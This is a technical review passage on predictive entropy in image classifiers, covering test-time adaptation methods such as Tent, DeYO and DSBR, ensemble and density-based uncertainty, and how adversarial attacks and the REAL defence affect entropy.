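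If a strange photograph has a code of 20, its logit gap is 40 and its entropy is nearly zero. This is lower than the entropy for any ordinary cat, although no training image had a similar code. With a linear final layer, confidence depends on how far the code is from the decision boundary, not on how close it is to the training data. Training lowers the loss on the training examples but doesn't directly limit confidence elsewhere.

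Unfamiliar images can get either low or high entropy, so entropy doesn't measure familiarity. With many dimensions, an image's code can be far from all the training codes but still close to a decision boundary, which makes its entropy high.

Shin and Kim also point out that, at any given code, the top probability changes fastest in one direction, and small movements at right angles to it have almost no effect. A ViT-B/16's code has 768 dimensions, which leaves 767 directions for small movements that cause no first-order change in the top probability. The same applies to entropy, which is also a single number computed from the code. Larger movements in those directions can still change either number.

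### What an ensemble adds

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble raises the entropy of their average prediction, but so does ambiguity in the image. To separate the two, let p_m be the prediction of network m, M the number of networks and p̄ their average prediction. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m‖p̄)

The first part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. It measures how unsure the networks are on their own, and it is high when the image itself is ambiguous, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*. The second part measures how far the networks' predictions differ from their average. This disagreement reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, which more training data could reduce. Take two networks and the four classes cat, dog, deer and frog:

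| Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 cat | 0.97 dog | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 0.49 cat, 0.49 dog | 0.49 cat, 0.49 dog | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.97 cat | 0.97 cat | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total entropy for different reasons. In the first, the networks confidently predict different classes, so at least one must be wrong. In the second, both networks split their probability between cat and dog. If the image really is ambiguous, no update should make the prediction certain, because the image lacks the information needed to choose between the two classes. An objective that uses only the entropy of the average prediction doesn't distinguish the two cases.

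The split can be wrong if the networks are poorly trained, because they can all be unsure about a clear image, which would look like ambiguity. The split also misses errors that all the networks share, as in the last row if the image shows a dog. Networks trained on the same data can easily share errors, and an attacker can also cause them.

### What distance from the training data adds

An ensemble needs a separate pass through each network. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, instead use one network and a second model that estimates how common each latent code was in training. They scale this density to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply all the logits by it before the softmax:

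p_c = exp(d(h) z_c) / Σ_k exp(d(h) z_k)

where d(h) is the scaled density at code h. With logits of 4, 2, 0 and 0 and a density of 1, the entropy is 0.51, as in the ordinary softmax. With a density of 0.1, the logits become 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the entropy rises to 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.39. The predicted class stays the same, but the network no longer claims to be certain about it.

Bui and Liu also penalise the encoder in training if small changes to an image can cause large changes to its code. Similar images should then have similar codes. But very different images can also have similar codes, so an unfamiliar image may still get a high density. The method can report the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using the ordinary softmax for ambiguity and the density for unfamiliarity. Bui and Liu report results competitive with leading uncertainty methods, with fewer parameters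 and faster predictions than other methods they compared.

An unfamiliar input can still be classified correctly, though, so distance alone can be a poor guide to errors. Gogulapati measured the distance from each code to the average code of its predicted class. Ranking predictions by this distance gave an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for entropy. Combining distance with entropy and top probability gave 0.881, so adding distance made the ranking worse. The combined score's 5,000 most trusted predictions included 34 errors instead of 8.

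In Shin and Kim's tests on ViT-B/16, two standard distance measures did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.423. Shin and Kim argue that most such distances repeat what the softmax already measures, namely how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another. Their method, CANARY, tries to isolate what the softmax misses:

1. It finds the 512 directions along which the codes of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them from every code.
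2. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from a new code to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the top probability into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference.
4. It combines the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight of 0.70 to 0.95 on the top probability.

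The average AUROCs over the 77 shifted sets were:

| Network | Top probability alone | CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

CANARY's gains over the top probability are small but consistent. Across five networks, its ranking was at least as good by AUROC in 379 of 385 tests, and the largest loss was 0.0002. It helped most where the top probability ranked errors worst. But it cannot detect an error if the image's code is typical of the wrong class, because the image is then close to that class by every distance measure.

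### Entropy before and after minimisation

Before an update, entropy varies between images because some are easier for the trained network to classify. These differences can help indicate which predictions are correct. Entropy minimisation lowers the entropy of both correct and incorrect predictions, so low entropy afterwards may show only that the optimisation worked.

The procedure pushes the share of predictions with low entropy towards 100%, among both correct and wrong predictions. Suppose that a classifier is 40% accurate and that after an update 95% of its correct predictions and 90% of its wrong ones have low entropy. By Bayes' rule, only 41.3% of the low-entropy predictions are then correct, barely more than the overall accuracy. With the rates from the original example, 82.4% were correct.

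Zhang and colleagues tracked how well a network's uncertainty identified its errors while different methods adapted it. They set the uncertainty threshold so that it flags 95% of the wrong predictions, and report the share of correct predictions that it also flags. Lower values of this false positive rate are better, and a score with no information about correctness would give 95%. These are the averages for a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, first with each corruption treated separately and then in one run through all 15 without resets:

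| Method | Accuracy, separate | False positives, separate | Accuracy, one run | False positives, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.8% | 67.5% | 39.8% | 68.4% |
| Tent | 52.8% | 70.1% | 59.8% | 71.8% |
| EATA | 62.1% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Tent with COME | 61.2% | 66.5% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| EATA with COME | 64.5% | 63.8% | 66.3% | 66.7% |

Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13 points when it adapted to each corruption separately, but its uncertainty became slightly worse at identifying errors. This decline came from snow and frost. On snow, where Tent collapsed, the false positive rate rose from 69.1% to 95.1%, so by this measure the uncertainty no longer helped identify errors. On frost, the rate rose from 64.1% to 87.7%. Over the other 13 corruptions, entropy fell substantially and accuracy rose from 41.8% to 58.0%, but the false positive rate fell only from 67.6%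 to 66.8%.

Ranking can get worse while accuracy improves. In the run without resets, EATA raised accuracy by 25 points, but the false positive rate rose from 68.4% to 70.3%. The rate fell when EATA adapted to each corruption separately, and with COME's loss it fell in both settings. Uncertainty can therefore still be informative after adaptation, sometimes more than before. It is informative because the shared update has improved the network's features, and lower entropy doesn't establish that they have improved.

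Zhang and colleagues also mixed noisy ImageNet images with photographs from outside the 1,000 classes. After ordinary entropy minimisation, the distribution of top probabilities was almost the same for correct predictions, wrong predictions and images outside the classes. Ranking predictions by confidence can still work to some extent, because it depends only on the order of the values, not their spacing. But a fixed threshold chosen before adaptation may accept nearly everything, in which case selective accuracy falls to about the overall accuracy.

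Zhang and colleagues excluded the images with the highest-entropy predictions from the update, but the network still became overconfident and its accuracy still collapsed on images with snow.

Minimizing entropy can move a classifier's predictions closer to the true class proportions on one dataset and further from them on another. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) adapted a tumour classifier trained on tissue images from one hospital to images from two others, where normal and tumour images were about equally common. At one of these hospitals, the share of images classified as normal fell from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true share of 49.8%. At the other, it rose from 85.0% to 100%, so the classifier missed every tumour and was right only on the 49.6% of images that were normal.

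At the second hospital, the distribution of predicted classes was already a warning sign before any update. The sign was even clearer in a test on ImageNet images with heavy fog. Nielen and colleagues found that the unadapted network labelled 25.5% of these images as geysers, although only 0.2% were, so at most about 1% of those predictions could be correct. After entropy minimisation, the network labelled 99.3% as geysers.

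A system that updates predictions should therefore store the entropy from before the update and use it to estimate how reliable the original answer is. If the update changes the answer from cat to dog, the stored entropy measures the network's confidence in cat, so it isn't evidence for dog. The new prediction's low entropy is only weak evidence for dog, because the update was designed to lower entropy.

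## Why can lowering entropy strengthen a wrong prediction?

The entropy gradient makes a single prediction more certain whether it is right or wrong. It can correct an error only indirectly, through the influence of other images or of the layers between the updated values and the logits. Researchers have described four conditions when this influence is missing or harmful: opposite answers have the same entropy, the network relies on misleading features, a shift has moved one class into another's region, or the network was already accurate.

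### Opposite answers with the same entropy

With two classes, let z be the cat logit minus the dog logit and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability of cat. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, state the following lemma:

H(σ(z)) = H(σ(−z))

Reversing the sign of z changes the probability of cat from p to 1 − p, and the two-class entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the same for both. Cat probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 both give an entropy of 0.13. With more classes, any reordering of the probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged.

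Shamsi and colleagues extend this from single predictions to whole classifiers. Suppose two parameter settings both give every test image a logit gap of at least M in absolute value, but give opposite labels to the images in some set S. As M grows, the average entropy under both settings approaches zero, so we cannot use entropy to tell the two settings apart.

For example, if every gap on 100 photographs is at least 5, neither setting's average entropy exceeds 0.04. The two settings could still disagree on 20 of the photographs, with exactly one setting right on each. If the first is right on 15 of those, the second is right on the other 5, and their accuracies differ by 10 points.

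The proposition also includes the incorrect claim that the accuracies must differ unless all the images in S have the same true label. If S contains one cat and one dog, and one setting labels both images "cat" while the other labels both "dog", each setting is right once. The accuracies are equal exactly when each setting is right on half of S.

The lemma proves that bad low-entropy solutions exist, but gradient descent might never reach them from a well-trained network. To see what happens in practice, Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO five times on images with severe zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed:

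| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. The runs' final parameters were also far apart, with an average distance of 0.51 between them, compared with the roughly 0.92 that each run had moved from the starting point.

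Zoom blur is an extreme case, however. The average of these runs matches the result that Shamsi and colleagues report for ViT-Base. In that result, accuracy varied between runs by 4.8 points on zoom blur but by 0.3 points or less on 11 of the 15 corruptions.

Their remedy is to keep three copies of the normalisation parameters, adapt each copy separately from the same starting point, and average the three predictions. An added loss term pushes the copies apart. In the version they favour, it penalises copies whose entropy gradients with respect to the image point in similar directions, so that the copies depend on different features. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward similar gradients, which is presumably a misprint.)

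| Test | DeYO | Three copies averaged | Three copies with gradient term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, one image per batch | 60.6% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Base, mixed corruptions | 57.1% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-50, mixed corruptions | 31.4% | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 46.7% | 48.8% | 51.3% |

Between 46% and 81% of each gain came from plain averaging, which often improves accuracy whatever the cause of the errors. SAR, which adapts a single network, reached 38.1% on ResNet-50 with mixed corruptions, better than all of these. Running three copies also takes about three times as long.

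The gains were largest in a few unstable cases. With one image per batch, DeYO's accuracy for ResNet-50 on foggy images averaged 35.1% and varied by about 6 points between runs. Three copies with the gradient term reached 58.9%, and fog alone accounted for 63% of the average gain over the 15 corruptions. This fits the idea that a single run can settle on a bad solution by chance. But zoom blur was also unstable for this network, and there the copies' accuracy was 25.6%, slightly below DeYO's 26.1%.

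### Features that were reliable only in training

A network can also be confidently wrong because it learned a shortcut. The Waterbirds dataset combines pictures of waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds. In training, most waterbirds appear over water, so a network can score well by recognising the background. That network tends to misclassify landbirds over water.

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* gives a condition for when an update on such an image does damage. Describe each image x by a list of factors v(x), such as the bird's shape and the background, with each factor between 0 and 1. A linear classifier computes the logit a = θ·v(x) and predicts ŷ = +1 (waterbird) if a is positive and ŷ = −1 (landbird) otherwise. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average factors of the waterbirds and the landbirds in the test data. The classifier separates the two classes by an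 average logit difference of

D = θ·(μ₊ − μ₋)

The paper calls an image *harmful* if an entropy-minimising update on it reduces D. Its Proposition 1 states that this happens if

ŷ v(x)·(μ₊ − μ₋) < 0

This follows from the two-class gradient, since one descent step adds ηa p(1 − p) v(x) to θ, where p = σ(a). Because a has the same sign as ŷ, the added term is a positive multiple of ŷ v(x), and D changes by the same multiple of the left-hand side.

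Suppose that in the test data most waterbirds are on land and most landbirds are over water. Compare a small landbird over open water with a clearly visible waterbird on land:

| Factor | Weight θ | μ₊ − μ₋ | Landbird over water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird shape | 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Water | 6 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Landbird shape | −4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Land | −6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
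| Logit | | | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Entropy | | | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| ŷ v(x)·(μ₊ − μ₋) | | | −0.46 | 0.66 |

The classifier predicts "waterbird" for both photographs. Its prediction for the first is wrong but has much lower entropy, because the water has a large weight. A filter that accepts only low-entropy predictions would keep the harmful photograph and could discard the helpful one.

Updating on a correct prediction can also be harmful. If the classifier recognises a waterbird mainly by the water behind it, updating on that photograph makes it rely more on water, which indicates the wrong class for most of the test images.

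The proposition assumes a linear classifier with cleanly separated factors, and checking its condition requires the test labels. But results on Waterbirds with a deep network agree with the proposition. In the group of images where the network did worst, the quarter with the lowest entropy was the least accurate. Heat maps for the most confident predictions showed that the network focused on the bird when the prediction was right and relatively more on the background when it was wrong.

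DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", therefore updates the network only on images where the prediction has low entropy and shuffling the image's patches lowers the predicted class's probability by more than a threshold. It gives more weight to images with lower entropy or a larger drop in that probability.

If shuffling an image's patches lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.97 to 0.40, the prediction probably depended on the bird's shape. If the probability only falls to 0.95, the colours and textures that survive shuffling were enough for the prediction. The test takes one extra forward pass. Shuffling patches worked better than shuffling individual pixels or covering the centre of the image.

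The paper compares methods on Waterbirds and on the misleadingly coloured digits of ColoredMNIST. The worst group is the combination of class and background, or class and colour, with the lowest accuracy:

| Method | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4% | 20.1% | 83.2% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 57.1% | 9.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
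| EATA | 60.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% | 52.4% |
| SAR | 58.4% | 12.4% | 82.6% | 53.4% |
| DeYO | 78.2% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 73.9% |

On Waterbirds, Tent lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points but lowered accuracy in the worst group by 10.8 points. EATA and SAR, which filter by entropy, did no better in that group. The shape test made a large difference on both datasets but a much smaller one on ImageNet-C with one corruption at a time, where DeYO reached 48.6% and EATA 47.8%.

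Shape is not always the reliable feature, though. When Nielen and colleagues applied DeYO to microscope images of tumours from different organs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.1%. On breast tissue from different hospitals, it rose from 87.4% to 92.7%. Texture and colour may be more informative in tissue than an object's outline, but these results don't isolate the effect of the shape test.

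The test also does not rule out collapse. In the original experiments, a ResNet-50 processing foggy images one at a time averaged 20.7% accuracy with DeYO, compared with 33.6% without adaptation. The DeYO results had a spread of 26.8 points between runs.

### Classes that have moved together

Before the first update, the tumour classifier that collapsed when Nielen and colleagues adapted it to a new hospital predicted tumours in only 15.0% of the images, although 50.4% showed them. It was therefore already missing at least 70% of the tumours.

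Nielen and colleagues attribute this to the way the shift moves the latent codes. In training, the encoder learns to put normal and tumour images in separate clusters, and the final layer learns a boundary between them. A new scanner or stain moves many tumour codes over the boundary into the normal cluster. The shift doesn't move the boundary, and neither does adaptation, because Tent and similar methods update only the normalisation layers.

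Entropy minimisation then moves the codes away from the boundary. Images with similar codes get similar gradients, so the misplaced tumours move deeper into the normal region along with the normal images. The shared update also affects the tumours that the classifier still labels correctly. When some of these cross the boundary, their gradients add to the push towards "normal" in the next step.

The proposed correction, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), gives every predicted class the same total weight in the loss. For a batch of B images and K classes, it minimises

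L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) / (K P̂(ŷ_i))

where P̂(ŷ_i) is the estimated share of images that the network assigns to image i's predicted class. If 85% of the predictions are "normal" and 15% are "tumour", a normal prediction gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and a tumour prediction gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. Each class then has half of the total weight.

With DSBR, a misclassified tumour still pushes towards "normal", but that push counts for less relative to the images still labelled as tumours. When there are many classes, DSBR estimates the shares with the same kind of running average as Mummadi and colleagues' method.

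Nielen and colleagues tested DSBR on four medical datasets: tumour tissue from four organs, mammograms, breast tissue from five hospitals, and brain scans. They trained on some hospitals, organs or collections and adapted to another. They measured accuracy after adaptation on a fifth of the images that they had kept out of the updates, because an average over the whole stream can hide a late collapse. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each class, so a two-class network that always answers "normal" scores 50%. These are the results for ResNet networks:

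| Method | Tumours, four organs | Mammograms | Breast tissue | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 86.6% | 59.4% | 87.4% | 42.9% |
| Tent | 88.5% | 58.8% | 87.9% | 44.3% |
| ROID | 87.2% | 56.6% | 94.8% | 44.4% |
| DSBR | 89.9% | 62.7% | 96.5% | 44.0% |

ROID is an earlier method that gives more weight to images with unusual predictions and averages the adapted parameters with the originals. On breast tissue, Tent improved results for some pairs of hospitals but collapsed to about 50% for many others, so its average makes it look less harmful than it was. DSBR did not collapse for any pair.

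DSBR's success is good evidence that the skew in predicted classes causes the collapse, because reducing the influence of the dominant class prevented it. The evidence that the clusters merge is weaker, because it comes largely from two-dimensional maps of the codes, which can distort distances. Tumours would also cross the boundary if both clusters shifted in the same direction without moving closer together. If the classes did merge in the final codes, the earlier layers must still have contained enough information to separate them, since the adapted network reached 96.5%.

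Equal weights can be wrong when one class really is more common for a while. On ImageNet-C with the images sorted by class, DSBR's default setting gave 42.2% accuracy with ViT-B/16, compared with 53.0% for Tent and 62.4% for DeYO. A slower running average raised DSBR's accuracy to 56.2%. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a good estimate of the predicted shares.

### Updates to a network that was already accurate

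An update can do harm even without a misleading feature or a severe shift. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested this on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images each. They started every test with a fresh copy of the same Wide ResNet and used batches of 200 images. To separate the effects of Tent's two steps, they also ran a version that only re-estimates the normalisation statistics:

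| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent | Gain from entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 1.9 points |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and new statistics alone accounted for 12.2 of those points. The entropy step helped most where the network was least accurate. On impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy was 27.1% without adaptation, 63.7% with new statistics and 67.0% with Tent.

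Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the confidence intervals for Tent and new statistics overlap widely, so the ranking is not established. But these intervals mostly reflect how much the benefit of adaptation varies between corruptions, which affects both methods. A paired comparison would test the ranking better, but they don't report one.

Tent did worse than no adaptation in 6 of the 75 conditions, and new statistics alone did worse in 7. These losses occurred under mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The entropy step made the losses larger. At the lowest brightness severity, new statistics alone lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, while Tent lowered it by 1.14.

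Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that entropy minimisation sharpens predictions that did not need it. This can explain only part of the loss at that brightness level, because new statistics alone caused about 70% of it. When there is little shift to correct, replacing statistics from the whole training set with estimates from 200 images may just add noise.

They also didn't record the confidence of individual predictions, so the sharpening is a conjecture. It could result from the shape of the entropy gradient. In an accurate network, most correct predictions are nearly certain and contribute little to the shared update. Undecided predictions contribute most, and they are wrong more often.

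The "inactive" method in the title is EATA, whose accuracy differed from that of new statistics by only 0.09 points on average. This may be due to one setting in the paper's reimplementation, which skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the average of earlier predictions is above 0.05. With ten classes and a roughly even average, this similarity cannot fall much below 1/√10 = 0.32, so the filter would reject almost every image. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is about 0.03, so the same threshold could work.

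Guha Majumdar and Saha ask whether an estimate of reliability could control the strength of each update, but they propose no remedy. Such a method would have to weaken updates on mildly altered images without losing the gains on badly corrupted ones.

### When only the confidence changes

Some of these failures change the predicted labels. The tumour classifier changed every remaining "tumour" prediction to "normal". At the lowest brightness severity, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points, so at least 114 of the 10,000 images went from a correct prediction to a wrong one. Because accuracy falls in these cases, the damage can be detected with labelled test images.

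In other cases, the predicted label was already wrong, and the update only makes it more probable. For example, Ulmer's recoding lowered the entropy while making the true word less probable. If the probability of a wrong label rises from 0.60 to 0.99 in a two-class problem, accuracy stays the same, but the log loss for that example rises from 0.92 to 4.61.

This matters when a system *abstains*, which means that it passes uncertain cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and a doctor reviews every scan for which its top probability is below 0.9:

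| | Accepted without review | Errors among them | Sent to the doctor | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 820 | 20 | 180 | 80 |
| After the update | 980 | 90 | 20 | 10 |

The update changes no predicted labels, so accuracy stays at 90%. But if the doctor corrects every error in the scans under review, 20 errors remain without the update and 90 with it. A stricter threshold could bring the remaining errors back to 20 if the update kept the predictions in the same order of confidence, but choosing that threshold would require labelled scans. In the worst group on Waterbirds, even the original order was unreliable. The quarter of images with the lowest entropy was the least accurate, and a reviewer would have seen those images last.

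Later decisions can also depend on the probability of a class other than the top prediction. If a classifier gives a scan a 40% probability of showing a tumour, it labels the scan "normal", but a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the probability exceeds 10% would still order one. If an update lowers the probability to 1%, the label stays the same, but the doctor would not order a biopsy. If a second test gave a result ten times as likely with a tumour as without one, the probability would rise by Bayes' rule from 40% to 87%, but from 1% to only 9%.

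A confidently misclassified image can also affect later updates. It passes the entropy filters that SAR and EATA use to select images, and it can enter a memory like Yan and Feng's, which stores low-entropy images as examples of their predicted class. The error becomes harder to undo because the entropy gradient almost vanishes when a prediction is nearly certain, and the small update that remains still pushes towards the wrong class.

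## What do adversarial attacks do to predictive entropy?

On natural images, wrong predictions usually have higher entropy than correct ones. An adversarial attack can reverse this, depending largely on how far it pushes the input past the decision boundary.

### Stopping at the boundary or going on

An ordinary attack changes an image's pixels, within a size limit, to raise the classifier's loss on the true class. With the log loss, −log p for the true class, the attack has no natural stopping point, because the loss keeps growing after the label has changed. Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with only the classes cat and dog:

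| Cat logit minus dog logit | Probability of cat | Loss | Growth in loss per unit fall in the gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

The entropy rises until the label changes, then falls. An attack that stops just past zero, where the label changes, leaves an uncertain prediction, while one that continues to −4 leaves a wrong prediction exactly as certain as the original correct one. The loss gradient also grows along the way, so it does not slow the attack at the boundary.

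Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, changes an image in many small steps that increase the classifier's loss, and usually continues well past the decision boundary. DeepFool looks for a small change that is just enough to alter the predicted label, so its images tend to end near the boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, point out that the classifier may be very uncertain about an image just across the boundary.

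Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, attribute the low entropy to probabilities adding up to 1, so that lowering one class's probability raises others. This explanation is sufficient for two classes, but with more, the lost probability could spread over several wrong classes. The log loss makes that unlikely because its gradient raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability, so the most probable wrong class tends to increase its lead over the other wrong classes.

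Using an ensemble does not necessarily reveal such an attack. Smith and Gal note that the disagreement between the ensemble's predictions can never exceed the entropy of their average. An attack that makes the average prediction nearly certain therefore leaves almost no disagreement.

### Entropy and error on attacked images

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, compared clean and PGD-attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The error rate rose with entropy on clean images, but on attacked images it was high even when entropy was very low. Above an entropy of 0.6, the error rate on attacked images rose with entropy again, which they attribute to weaker attacks that leave images more like natural ones.

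Part of this pattern follows from the attack's success. In their main results, PGD left undefended networks with at most 0.5% accuracy on these three datasets, so the error rate was high at every entropy. The more informative finding is that so many of the errors had low entropy.

They also compared seven attacks, including PGD and DeepFool, and found a negative correlation between attack strength and entropy on all three datasets. However, they measured strength by classification loss. Past the boundary in the table above, a higher loss always means a lower entropy, so some of the correlation follows from how loss and entropy are defined. The correlation does not establish that larger pixel changes lower entropy.

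Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar pattern in networks that output a distribution over possible class probabilities. The spread of this distribution measures uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well certainty identified correct predictions, fell from 92.9–98.7 without an attack to 0–3.0 under the largest PGD attack. Part of this drop occurred because the score falls when correct predictions become rare. But predictions on the attacked images were also about as certain as those on the originals, and in one example the networks classified a frog as a deer or bird with high certainty. A weaker, single-step attack was easier to detect in two of the four networks.

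But not all adversarial examples have low entropy. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) found higher entropy on 1,000 PGD-attacked examples than on 1,000 ordinary ones. Ma, Fu and colleagues found no low-entropy pattern for adversarial patches, which cover part of an image. They suggest this is because a patch has to work on many images, so it fits each one less closely.

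Entropy under attack also depends on how the network was trained. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning kept higher entropy under attack than conventionally trained ones, even when their predictions were wrong. It illustrates the difference with the predictions (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), whose entropies are 1.09 and 0.11. It attributes the higher entropy to the reinforcement-trained network's smaller and less stable gradients, which make each attack step less effective.

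An entropy-based detector therefore needs to know whether an attack raises or lowers entropy. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) assumed higher uncertainty for attacked images in most of its detection experiments and lower uncertainty in one. It cautions that assuming lower uncertainty is no defence by itself, because it relies on already knowing that the attack made the network very confident.

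### REAL: raise the entropy, then lower it

Ma, Fu and colleagues used the low-entropy pattern to design REAL, a method that changes an attacked image's pixels but not the network's weights. Minimising entropy directly would make the network even more confident in a wrong prediction, so REAL first raises the entropy and then lowers it.

REAL adds these steps to existing methods that correct images with an *auxiliary task*, a second task that needs no labels. The classifier and the auxiliary task share an encoder and train together. One such task is reconstruction, where a decoder rebuilds the image from its latent code. Another is label consistency, where the network should make the same prediction for an image and a transformed copy, such as a rotated one. SOAP, the main method that REAL extends, changes the pixels to lower the auxiliary loss L_aux.

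Let x be the image, δ a change to its pixels, p(x) the classifier's prediction and ε the size limit. The entropy-raising stage minimises

L_aux(x + δ₁) − β₁ H(p(x + δ₁)), with ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε

and produces a "mask" image x′ = x + δ₁. The entropy-lowering stage then starts from x′ and minimises

L_aux(x′ + δ₂) + β₂ H(p(x′ + δ₂)), with ‖δ₂‖ ≤ ε

As written, each stage has its own limit, so together they can move the image by up to 2ε.

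The weights depend on the current entropy as a fraction V of its maximum:

β₁ = α(1 − V)² and β₂ = αV²

with α = 0.25 in the experiments. REAL treats low entropy as a sign of a strong attack. An image with V = 0.1 gets β₁ = 0.20, while one with V = 0.5 gets only 0.06. In the entropy-lowering stage, undecided images get the larger weight.

The full procedure also has rules for when to start and stop:

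1. If the auxiliary loss and the entropy are both below thresholds based on their averages for clean images, REAL returns the image unchanged.
2. Otherwise it runs both stages, for up to five rounds.
3. After each round, it stops if both values are below their thresholds, or if the auxiliary loss is below its threshold and the predicted label has changed.

The starting rule relies on the auxiliary loss to detect the attacks that REAL was built for, because a confident error has low entropy and passes the entropy test. On CIFAR-10 with label consistency, the rule's detection accuracy was 82.6% to 88.4%, depending on the attack. Ma, Fu and colleagues did not use the rule with reconstruction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the auxiliary loss did not separate clean from attacked images.

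The rules can also cause errors on clean images. A clean image with a confident prediction and an unusually high auxiliary loss looks like a strong attack, so raising its entropy gets a large weight. REAL may then accept a result because the label has changed, even though the original label was right.

### Results with and without REAL

These are the accuracies with SOAP alone and with REAL added. The worst case is the lowest accuracy under any of the seven attacks in these tests:

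| Dataset, network and auxiliary task | Clean, SOAP | Clean, with REAL | Worst case, SOAP | Worst case, with REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, reconstruction | 97.6% | 97.4% | 55.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, reconstruction | 78.1% | 67.8% | 17.3% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, label consistency | 84.1% | 78.8% | 51.0% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, label consistency | 91.9% | 91.0% | 53.6% | 58.6% |
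| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, label consistency | 52.9% | 44.3% | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18, label consistency | 42.0% | 30.9% | 5.7% | 13.4% |

REAL raised worst-case accuracy in every row, but with ResNet-18 it lowered accuracy on clean images by between 5 and 11 points, so it would reduce overall accuracy where attacks are rare. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it lost 8.6 points on clean images and gained 7.6 under the worst-case attack, so more than half the images would have to come from that attack for overall accuracy to improve. REAL also raised the processing time per CIFAR-10 image from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds.

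The gains were larger with ADP, which purifies images using a learned model of natural images. With ADP, the entropy stages raised a ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.1% to 92.1% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 92.7%.

### What leads to the right class?

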